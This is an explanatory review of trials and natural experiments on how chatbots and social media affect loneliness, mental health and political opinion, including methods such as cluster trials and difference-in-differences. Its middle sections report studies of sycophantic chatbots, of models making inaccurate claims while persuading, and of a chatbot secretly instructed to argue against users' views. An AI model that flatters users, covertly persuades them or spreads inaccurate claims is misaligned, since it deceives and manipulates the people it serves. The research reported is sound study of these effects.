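Developers choose how friendly a chatbot is, so trials can directly test the effects of that choice. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave 2,028 British adults one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. They made the versions with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. The warmer versions' replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and other talk about the model itself. Participants discussed either personal matters or British politics with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

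At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, but people with the warm versions had become more attached. They felt about six points sadder when each week's conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was near that level of warmth.

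Warmth had no detectable effect on people's health over the month. The estimated effect was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) on social health, which combined loneliness and social contact. These intervals rule out effects much larger than 0.1 SD, so this null result is far more informative than the one for Replika. However, the study compared one chatbot with another, so it would not detect an effect that both had to the same degree.

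People who discussed personal matters with the AI finished with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed politics. To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. Relative to these people, the politics group had improved and the personal group was about the same. The researchers therefore suggest that people who discussed personal matters missed a benefit but suffered no direct harm, though the study did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

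The team also looked for what it considers a sign of dependence, which is growing sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The team estimates that one more person would show it for every 23 given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. A pattern in survey answers falls well short of a diagnosis. It may be an early warning, but a month was too short to show whether these people would be harmed.

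A chatbot can also win people over by agreeing with them, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that took their side, while others got a neutral version, a version that challenged them or no AI. The topics were questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because sycophancy seemed most likely to do harm there.

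People generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) among those who used the flattering version than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the flattering version were also less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD), though they didn't spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think friends seemed less satisfying by comparison with an AI that was so quick to understand.

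The evidence for a broader change is weaker. Flattery did not significantly affect the other three main outcomes: how well people felt understood by other people, how open they were to being wrong, and whether they rated themselves above average. The drop in satisfaction came from a measure the team had registered as exploratory. The change in where people would go for advice appeared early and then held steady.

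In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or see that person's side less well. This is somewhat reassuring, given that flattered users in the experiments mentioned earlier were less willing to make up after a quarrel. But users may resist a remedy. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

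### Asking ChatGPT users to stop

None of these trials shows how an established habit affects people who mostly use an assistant for work and errands. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this through a deactivation study, in which researchers pay current users to stop for a time. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

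The team randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to give them up for one day. Because the control group also gave up something, its members had less reason to drop out or to guess what the researchers hoped to find. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices. Of those who finished the trial, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had kept to the rules.

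The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 |
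| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |

Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader wellbeing, either during the trial or two weeks later. The groups did not differ significantly in average time spent socialising, but the gap between them widened as the trial went on, and that trend was significant.

Part of the change may have come from people turning to others instead of ChatGPT. When the team asked the two-week group about their social lives, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% were negative or mixed. Some people had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. But only 7.7% of the answers explicitly described turning to people instead of AI, and slightly more mentioned free time or fewer distractions. Earlier studies found that people who gave up social media also did more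 with others offline, so part of the benefit may come from spending less time on a screen. A comparison group that gave up some other website could help test this.

The main weakness is that people reported their own loneliness and knew which group they were in. Someone who has gone without ChatGPT for a fortnight may expect to feel closer to other people and answer accordingly. The follow-up gives another reason to be cautious about self-reports. The two-week group reported using AI 0.43 SD less than the control group did, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. Those records varied so much from person to person that a real difference could have gone undetected. However, people who simply wanted to report good news would probably have reported a better mood too, and the participants did not report one.

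The statistical evidence is also modest. Loneliness was one of two outcomes for which the team had registered separate predictions, and the team did not correct for testing both. The simplest correction would raise the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team had also planned the sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one it found. When a trial is too small to reliably detect an effect, statistically significant estimates of that effect tend to be too large.

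More people dropped out of the control group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because the control group earned $5.71 for giving up AI and the two-week group earned $80. If the people who left the control group were less lonely than those who stayed, the trial would exaggerate the benefit of stopping. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for who had dropped out, but they could adjust only for traits they had measured. The sample also excluded people unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, who may be the ones who rely on it most.

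One result fits the idea of a slow harm. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily time spent using it made no difference. People might gradually turn to an assistant for small things they once asked of one another. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and the researchers could not assign people a longer history with ChatGPT.

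The study doesn't contradict the null results for Replika and for warmer chatbots. The Replika trial was too small to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, and it added ten minutes of chat to people's days without replacing the help they got from others. Everyone in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to an AI, so there was no group without AI to compare them with. Together, the results make it plausible that everyday use of assistants replaces some contact with people, but the direct evidence is one trial with a small effect. That trial needs repeating with a larger sample and, if possible, records of whom people meet or call.

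### Political persuasion in a paid conversation

An assistant might also change its users' political beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. For two of the models, conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

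A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change. This is unusually good evidence of persistence for this field, where most trials end with a survey on the last day.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. But the extra information was often less reliable. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of the claims inaccurate.

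The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the team told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. Persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

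### Persuasion in ordinary use

Researchers paid people to have all these conversations, and few people spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about tax policy of their own accord. Velez and colleagues therefore built their own chatbot, with web search and other usual features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, the team secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The other participants used the chatbot without this instruction, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

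Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD; 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted about one vote in 100, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted 21 in 100.

This is partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered it, even though the team had chosen a topic related to work and money. The team then added an economics news story and suggested questions for everyone, but four in ten of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

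The rarity of the hidden arguments explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction increased the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, its effect on those who met the argument was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 SD, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

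The team measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, which also favours it in the comparison. If the effect faded as quickly as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, 0.13 to 0.15 SD would remain after a month. This rough calculation mixes different topics and models, but it suggests that the lasting advantage of an open conversation is about four to one rather than ten to one.

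Small doses of persuasion could add up to a slow harm. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys and found no significant effect in any of them and no clear upward trend. People whose usual topics led to more of the persuasive conversations were no more persuaded than others. These results are good evidence that the effects of passing remarks on one issue don't build up quickly. They are weaker evidence about a chatbot that leans the same way on many issues for years, or one that draws on slanted sources without being instructed to persuade.

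The trial probably made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary use, because the team paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. A determined company could argue more forcefully, but its users might notice. Even though the trial's arguments were restrained, people in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely than others to think that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 SD) or trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD), and they were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers. Auditors who regularly ask the same questions could therefore notice a new slant long before a survey detected any change in public opinion.

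## Why can effects on a society differ from effects on its members?

Nearly all the trials described so far changed a feed or an assistant for one person at a time and left that person's friends, colleagues and newspapers as they were. These trials therefore measured local effects, while most public worry about social media and AI concerns the global effects of mass adoption. Local and global effects can differ in size and even in direction.

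### Local and global effects in symbols

Suppose a person's loneliness, *Y*(*u*, *s*), depends on whether they use a system (*u* is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user) and on the share *s* of other people who use it. The figures below are invented and use a ten-point scale on which higher scores mean more loneliness.

| | Everyone else uses it (*s* = 1) | Nobody else uses it (*s* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
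| The person uses it (*u* = 1) | 6.0 | Not needed here |
| The person abstains (*u* = 0) | 5.8 | 5.0 |

local effect = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1) = 6.0 − 5.8 = 0.2

global effect = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) = 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.0

The difference of 0.8 is the harm to someone who abstains in a society of users. A trial that pays individuals to stop can't detect it, because both groups in the trial live among users. A larger trial of the same kind would estimate the 0.2 more precisely but still wouldn't measure the 1.0.

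Now suppose that people who abstain while others use the app score 6.3 for loneliness instead of 5.8, because their friends make all their plans in it. Anyone who quits alone becomes 0.3 points lonelier, so a trial would show a benefit from using the system. Yet everyone would still be a full point less lonely if nobody used it.

*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) defines the two effects similarly and applies them to a long-running dispute. The mental health of American teenagers has worsened since about 2012, and some researchers blame the mass adoption of social media. Critics reply that people who quit social media in trials feel only slightly better. In the largest such trials, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), six weeks off Facebook improved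 people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041.

Felton takes no position on whether such effects are small, but argues that the trials don't test what is in dispute, which is the effect of joining social media and using it for years. Participants instead quit for weeks, while almost everyone they know keeps using it.

### Quitting may not undo the effects of joining

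To learn how social media has affected a 16-year-old who joined at 14, researchers would need to compare her two years of use with the same two years without it. A typical trial instead takes people who have already used it for two years and compares three more weeks of use with three weeks off. If she has acquired a habit of measuring herself against influencers, three weeks off may do little to change it. A newcomer of the same age might pick up the habit in three weeks of use.

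This is hysteresis in a single person. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the language app Duolingo. If long-standing users stopped for a week, they would keep nearly all of their French or Spanish, and a careless researcher would conclude that the app had taught them almost nothing. The trial of X's algorithm fits the same pattern, since turning the algorithm on changed people's opinions but turning it off did not.

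A whole society may also fail to return to its earlier state after giving up a system, like the online forum that lost its volunteers. *Y*(0, 0) then has two values, one for a society that never adopted the system and one for a society that gave it up. Even a trial in which everyone quit would measure only the second value, so it would understate the effect of adoption.

The length of a trial also matters because an effect can change size or direction over time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of smokers who stop for two weeks. They become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking appear to improve mood and keep weight down. The benefits of stopping take much longer to appear. Felton notes that a short trial could also overstate a benefit, because people who feel better after leaving social media may get used to the change and return to their usual mood.

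A ranking system both responds to its users' tastes and influences them, so researchers who measure people's choices only once can't tell how much of those tastes came from the system.

### How effects pass from person to person

Felton describes several ways that other people's use of social media could harm a teenager who has quit it. Her friends may show her posts on their own phones. If social media makes them anxious, some of that anxiety may spread to her. They may also meet in person less often, or make plans where she can't see them. News organisations may publish more bad news because it spreads well online, and she will read it whether or not she has an account. Institutions can also adapt in helpful ways, for example when public pressure leads platforms to remove harmful posts.

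Spillover also affects trials of feeds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that reshared posts shrank the measured effects of the newest-first feed in the 2020 trial on Facebook and Instagram, as they probably did in Twitter's holdout experiment.

Some of the best measurements of spillover come from experiments on voting. During the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers ran a randomised experiment on 61 million Facebook users, testing messages that encouraged them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote. Another 280,000 voted because a close friend had received the message, making the total effect more than five times the direct one.

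Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Messages at the top of the feed and within it raised a person's chance of voting by 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend assigned the message at the top of the feed raised it by another 0.10 points. People had about five close friends on average, so friends added roughly 0.5 points. But about 98% of users were assigned that message, so almost everyone in the control group had friends who were too. An ordinary comparison between the groups therefore detects the direct effect but misses the spillover from friends. Jones and colleagues estimate that the campaign produced 90,000 extra votes directly and 180,000 through friends.

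The direct effect became statistically significant only after the team adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, and the estimated total assumes that five friends have five times the influence of one. The ratio of indirect to direct votes fell from nearly five in 2010 to two in 2012. Messages within the feed about friends who had voted had no detectable effect on the friends of people who saw them. The experiments show that spillover can exceed a direct effect, but researchers can't apply these ratios to loneliness or political hostility.

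### Products that people use but would rather not have

Fear of exclusion can lead people to use a product that they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this a product market trap and describe an experiment on it with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A random draw then set the amount of a real offer, which gave students a reason to answer truthfully. The team also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to give up the platform together.

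| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, if they alone leave | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Users, if the team also asks the others to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Users, if everyone leaves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Users and non-users together, if everyone leaves | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

By the usual economic measure, TikTok was worth $55 a month to its average user in this group. Yet the same users would on average have paid to remove it from the whole campus, themselves included. They judged the local effect of using TikTok to be good and the global effect to be bad. Non-users disliked it even more, and 83% of them would have paid to be rid of it. Only 5% of the students said they would prefer a world without Maps, so they were not simply hostile to apps.

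The evidence is weaker for Instagram. Only 46% of its users put a negative value on its presence, so most would not have paid to remove it. The answers about TikTok also depended on the question. Although 60% of its users put a negative value on its presence when money was involved, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. These are also students' predictions about four weeks on one campus, so researchers would still need to remove the platform and measure how people fare.

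### Randomising whole groups

Researchers can measure something closer to a global effect by randomising clusters, which are groups of people who affect one another, such as schools, villages or households. If they ask every pupil in 100 schools to quit and leave another 100 schools alone, most of the quitters' friends will have quit too.

Technology companies already use this method to test new features. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes its use at the video platform Kuaishou, where people in a treatment group share videos with people in the control group, which makes the measured effect too small. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that companies have known about this problem for decades, but that the academic studies of Meta's effects on society still randomised individuals.

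A recent trial in Indonesia compared quitting social media individually with quitting it together. The polling company SMRC and Princeton University recruited 1,502 adult social media users in 30 provincial capitals. They asked 399 to give up social media for a month and another 701 to do so along with any willing adults in their household, and left 402 as a control group. The table, based on SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026), shows how each group's scores changed relative to the control group's on scales from 0 to 100.

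| Outcome | Quit alone | Quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mental wellbeing | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Positive feelings | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Sleep quality | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Anxiety | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Depression | −2.1 | −1.4 |

Four of the five results favour quitting together, and Felton regards the trial as suggestive evidence that larger interventions have larger effects per person. In SMRC's main analysis, quitting with the household significantly improved overall wellbeing, sleep and anxiety, while quitting alone significantly improved only sleep. The evidence is no more than suggestive because the household group was much larger, which makes statistical significance easier to reach, and because SMRC reports no test comparing the two groups.

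Money is another possible explanation. Each household member who agreed to quit was also paid, so these households stood to earn more, though most of the payment came after the final survey. On the other hand, Felton notes that only about a third of the other household members complied, and the difference between the groups might have been larger if more had.

### The price of a cluster trial

Small effects are expensive to detect even when researchers randomise individuals. By the usual conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group, or arm, is roughly:

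people per arm = 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD, about the size of the fall in polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, takes about 17,400 people per arm. That is a hundred times as many as it takes to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, the size Zhao and colleagues planned for in their trial of giving up ChatGPT.

Cluster trials need more people still, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another. They share teachers, neighbourhoods and local events, so the hundredth pupil from one school adds less information than the first pupil from another. Statisticians describe the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation among pupils that lies between schools. They then calculate how far it inflates the required sample:

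design effect = 1 + (pupils per school − 1) × intraclass correlation

For 200 schools of 100 pupils and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. The trial's 20,000 pupils therefore provide only as much information as about 3,400 unrelated individuals (20,000 / 5.95), enough to detect an effect of about 0.10 SD. Detecting 0.03 SD would require about 2,100 schools. Adding pupils from the same schools would hardly help, since 1,000 from each of the 200 schools would be equivalent to only about 3,900 individuals.

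A trial that randomizes whole schools needs far fewer of them if the global effect is large. Suppose the SD of loneliness in the invented example is two points. The local effect is then 0.1 SD, and a trial of individuals would need about 1,600 people per arm to detect it. The global effect is 0.5 SD, which in theory takes only about four schools per arm, with 100 pupils each. That is too few to rely on, because chance differences between schools are hard to estimate from a handful of them. A trial with 200 schools could easily detect a global effect of that size.

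Dan Lewer and Amy Orben lead a cluster trial in Bradford, England, that was due to start recruiting in September 2026. They plan to randomise 30 to 36 school year groups with about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15, according to the trial's entry in a public register (ISRCTN, *The IRL Trial*, 2026). For six weeks, an app will limit pupils in half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it at night. The main outcome is anxiety.

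If the intraclass correlation were 0.05, these pupils would provide as much information as about 580 independent individuals, and the trial could detect an effect of about 0.23 SD. A correlation of 0.02 would lower the detectable effect to about 0.16 SD, and the questionnaire that pupils complete at the start should lower it further. Each school will have year groups in both conditions, which makes the comparison fairer but allows spillover between siblings and friends in different years.

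Even a perfect school trial would leave out part of the global effect. A few schools quitting won't make newspapers and platforms change their behaviour, so Felton thinks researchers would need much of a country's population to quit before they could measure how institutions respond.

### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that social media has a large global effect. If existing trials don't test the hypothesis, they can't refute or support it. Felton defends the hypothesis against only one line of criticism and accepts that economic problems have plausibly harmed teenagers' mental health as well.

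Interactions between people can also shrink an effect. An AI model that writes persuasive messages might win votes for a party when no other party has it, but win none once the others have it too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues agree that feedback can dampen or reverse an effect, and describe a case where trials probably overstate one. Labels that correct false posts can work well on people who see them, but a model based on data from the 2020 US election predicted that X's community notes, labels written by users, would barely reduce exposure to misinformation, because many posts spread widely before a note appears and others never get one.

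Bak-Coleman and colleagues nevertheless expect trials on social media to understate effects in general. That is reasonable where spillover makes the groups more alike, but their argument needs an estimate of the size of the error for polarisation or mental health, and they don't give one. The local effect of Facebook on emotional state is 0.060 SD. The global effect would be 0.3 SD, a serious harm, if it were five times as large, but only 0.03 SD if feedback halved it. We can't tell from the trials of individuals which multiplier is right.

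Small local effects are also some evidence against large global ones. If social media harmed people mainly through what they see on their own screens, and the harm faded when they stopped looking, those who quit should feel much better. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a review of existing studies, which found that giving up social media makes people feel neither better nor worse. Given such results, a large global effect is possible only if most of the harm comes through other people or lasts after a person quits.

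The sceptics' most serious objection is that the hypothesis may be impossible to test. If a trial of individuals finds nothing, defenders of the hypothesis can say that everyone else was still online. If a trial of schools finds nothing, they can say that the rest of the country was still online, and if a national ban has no effect, they can say that the damage was already permanent. Any of these explanations may be true, but together they would make the hypothesis compatible with every possible result. Someone who believed the opposite, that social media had greatly improved teenagers' mental health, could explain away the same results in the same way.

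### What would count against a large global effect

Those who believe in a large global effect can answer this objection by saying in advance which results would change their minds. Felton, for example, predicts that if scale matters, studies of whole groups should find larger effects than comparable studies of individuals. If a series of well-run cluster trials found the same small effects as trials of individuals, that would be evidence against large spillover within those groups.

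A more direct test would measure abstainers. In the invented example, most of the global effect is the difference between an abstainer among users (5.8) and an abstainer in a place where nobody uses the system (5.0). Researchers could look for this difference with a two-stage trial. They would randomly assign each school to a 10% or 90% group, then ask that share of its pupils, chosen at random, to quit. If spillover is large, pupils who quit should fare better in schools where most others quit too, and so should pupils who never had an account. If actual use differed greatly between the two groups of schools, but their abstainers differed by less than 0.1 SD even at the upper end of the confidence interval, it would be hard to argue that classmates' use does great harm.

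That trial could still miss harm that lasts after people quit. To test for it, researchers would have to start with children who have never used social media, encourage whole schools of them to stay off it for several years, and compare them with schools that were not encouraged. If most children in the first group stayed off, most in the second joined, and the two groups' mental health was still the same, the result would count heavily against a large global effect. The design would rule out past use, a short trial and classmates' habits as explanations, leaving only influences from outside the schools, such as changes in the news or the wider culture. The practical obstacle is that children may join anyway, and a trial in which both groups end up on social media tests very little.

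By this standard, the Bradford trial can answer only part of the question. A precise null result would be evidence against a large, quick benefit from limiting social media for a whole year group. We would learn much less from it about the effects of joining social media or using it for years, because most of the pupils will probably have used it before and will still have an hour a day of it.

National age limits could test the influences that school trials leave out. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026) describes a planned study of such restrictions using two decades of data. A null result in the first year would be weak evidence against an effect, since many teenagers would already have used social media for years. The evidence would be much stronger if children who grew up under an effective limit, with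 few of their friends online, later had the same rates of anxiety and depression as similar children in countries without one.

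## Can roll-outs, outages and population trends reveal an effect?

Whole populations sometimes gain or lose access to a system through events researchers don't control. Facebook opened at some American colleges more than a year before others, and Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month. These natural experiments can capture part of the global effect, because friends and classmates gain or lose access together. But nobody assigned the colleges or countries at random, so researchers have to argue that the affected places would otherwise have changed in the same way as the rest.

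### Two ways to build a comparison

The most common method is difference-in-differences. In the invented example below, a social app launches at one college but not at another, and researchers survey students at both colleges before and after the launch.

| Share of students who feel lonely | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College that gets the app | 20% | 27% | +7 points |
| College without the app | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

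The estimated effect is 7 − 3 = 4 percentage points. Subtracting each college's starting level removes any lasting difference between them, such as one having richer students. Subtracting the second college's change removes the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as a recession.

The key assumption is that, without the app, loneliness would have changed by the same amount at both colleges, and so would have risen by three points at the first. Nobody can observe this. Researchers can check whether loneliness followed the same trend at both colleges in earlier years, but that doesn't guarantee it would have continued to do so.

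The assumption also depends on whether we measure change in points or percentages. Loneliness at the second college rose by three points, or 30%. If it would have risen by 30% at the first college without the app, it would have gone from 20% to 26%, and the app's effect would be one point instead of four. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, argues that such estimates are most credible when the groups start at similar levels, because the choice of measure then matters little.

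When no single place makes a good comparison, researchers can build one from several places, a method called synthetic control. For example, if an app reaches one country between the second and third years of a survey but never reaches countries A and B, researchers can combine survey data from A and B to make the comparison.

| Share of people who feel lonely | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
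| Country with the app | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Country A | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| Country B | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| Half A, half B | 20% | 22% | 24% |

An equal mix of A and B matches the first country exactly until the app arrives. The mix then reaches 24%, so the estimated effect is three points. In a real study, a computer chooses the weights using data from many places over a longer period. Researchers then repeat the calculation for places that never got the app. If many of those places also show gaps of three points, the original gap may be due to chance.

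### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best-known study of this kind is *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and reached most American colleges by the end of 2005. The researchers worked out when it arrived at 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of its front page, and combined those dates with a national student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008. The main analysis used about 360,000 responses.

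Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' scores on an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. They found no sign that mental health trends had differed between the groups of colleges beforehand. The effect was larger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus and missed social events there.

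The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined. This makes it a rough check on whether global effects are much larger than local ones. Facebook's arrival had an effect of 0.07 SD on severe depression, and an earlier trial that paid individuals to leave Facebook found an effect of 0.09 SD on a similar question. Braghieri and colleagues say the similarity could mean most of the harm came from students' own use, but they warn that the two studies differ in period, population and method.

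Eckles's main objection is that Facebook opened first at elite universities and last at a group that included many community colleges. Students in the first group already had worse mental health, and the gap between them and the last group was about as large as the estimated effect. The estimate also loses statistical significance if either group is left out, and it falls to 0.059 SD without the first. Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had used Facebook the longest and may have been more vulnerable, so leaving it out could make the average effect look too small. That is a reasonable explanation for the lower estimate, but it doesn't address the concern that the mental health of such different students might have changed differently even without Facebook.

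Another analysis compares students who took the same survey at the same college but had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because they enrolled in different years. The harm seemed to grow with exposure over the first two and a half years, as a slow harm would. On balance, the study is good evidence that Facebook's arrival harmed students' mental health somewhat, but weaker evidence of how much. It can't show whether today's ranking systems do the same, because Facebook then had profiles and friend lists but no feed.

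Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. The estimate assumes that Facebook's effects stayed the same for 15 years and did not accumulate, which their finding about longer exposure makes doubtful.

### Outages, hate crime and mobile internet

An outage allows the opposite test because it briefly removes a system from people who already use it. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied attacks on refugees in Germany. The New York Times' *Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany, New Research Suggests* reports that the data covered 3,335 attacks over two years, and that towns with above-average Facebook use had more of them. That pattern alone proves little, because towns with heavy Facebook use may differ in other ways.

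The researchers therefore looked at timing. When anti-refugee posts on Facebook became more common, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar towns. Posts on other subjects did not predict attacks. During major Facebook or internet outages, the link between posts and attacks disappeared. A lasting difference between towns couldn't easily explain this, because it would still have been present during the outages.

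The 2019 draft states that outages "fully undo" the correlation. The abstract of the 2020 version omits that phrase and concludes that social media can help violence spread. The more cautious wording seems right, since major outages are rare and short, and a link can seem to vanish when few attacks occur during them. An internet outage also cuts people off from messaging apps and news sites, so its effects can't be attributed to Facebook alone. Outage studies detect only effects that depend on access at that moment, so even a perfect one would miss any lasting change in what people thought of refugees.

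Researchers have used the spread of mobile networks to study slower changes in politics. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined data on the expansion of 3G, the first widely used mobile broadband, with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of governments fell as coverage grew, but only where the internet was uncensored. In a summary for the World Economic Forum (2019), they reported that going from no coverage to full coverage raised the vote share of left-wing populists by 6% and of right-wing populists by 7%, based on 87 elections in 30 European democracies.

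Network companies may choose to build in regions that are changing for other reasons, so this study also relies on parallel trends. It measures access to the whole mobile internet, not just social media. The fall in approval is also not clearly a harm. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G helped people learn about real corruption, and that coverage raised approval in the few countries with the least corruption. A monitoring system that classed every fall in trust as a harm would have included falls that occurred because voters were better informed.

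Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that natural experiments on social media have found increases in hate crime, polarisation and support for populists, and that their results are more consistent and worrying than those of randomised trials. Longer exposure of whole communities could explain the difference. It could also be that researchers tend to publish natural experiments that find an effect and abandon those that don't.

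### Bans and uneven use of chatbots

OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected on privacy grounds. Several teams used the ban as a natural experiment. For example, *Beyond Code* (2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used synthetic control and found that output in Italy fell considerably but soon recovered, apparently because people got round the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) supports this explanation. In the first working week of the ban, Google searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply in Italy compared with the estimated level without the ban. Researchers count people who get round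 a ban as having lost access, so they underestimate the effect of losing it. A month is also too short to show much about slow harms, and a ban, like a trial that asks people to quit, may not reverse the effects of earlier use.

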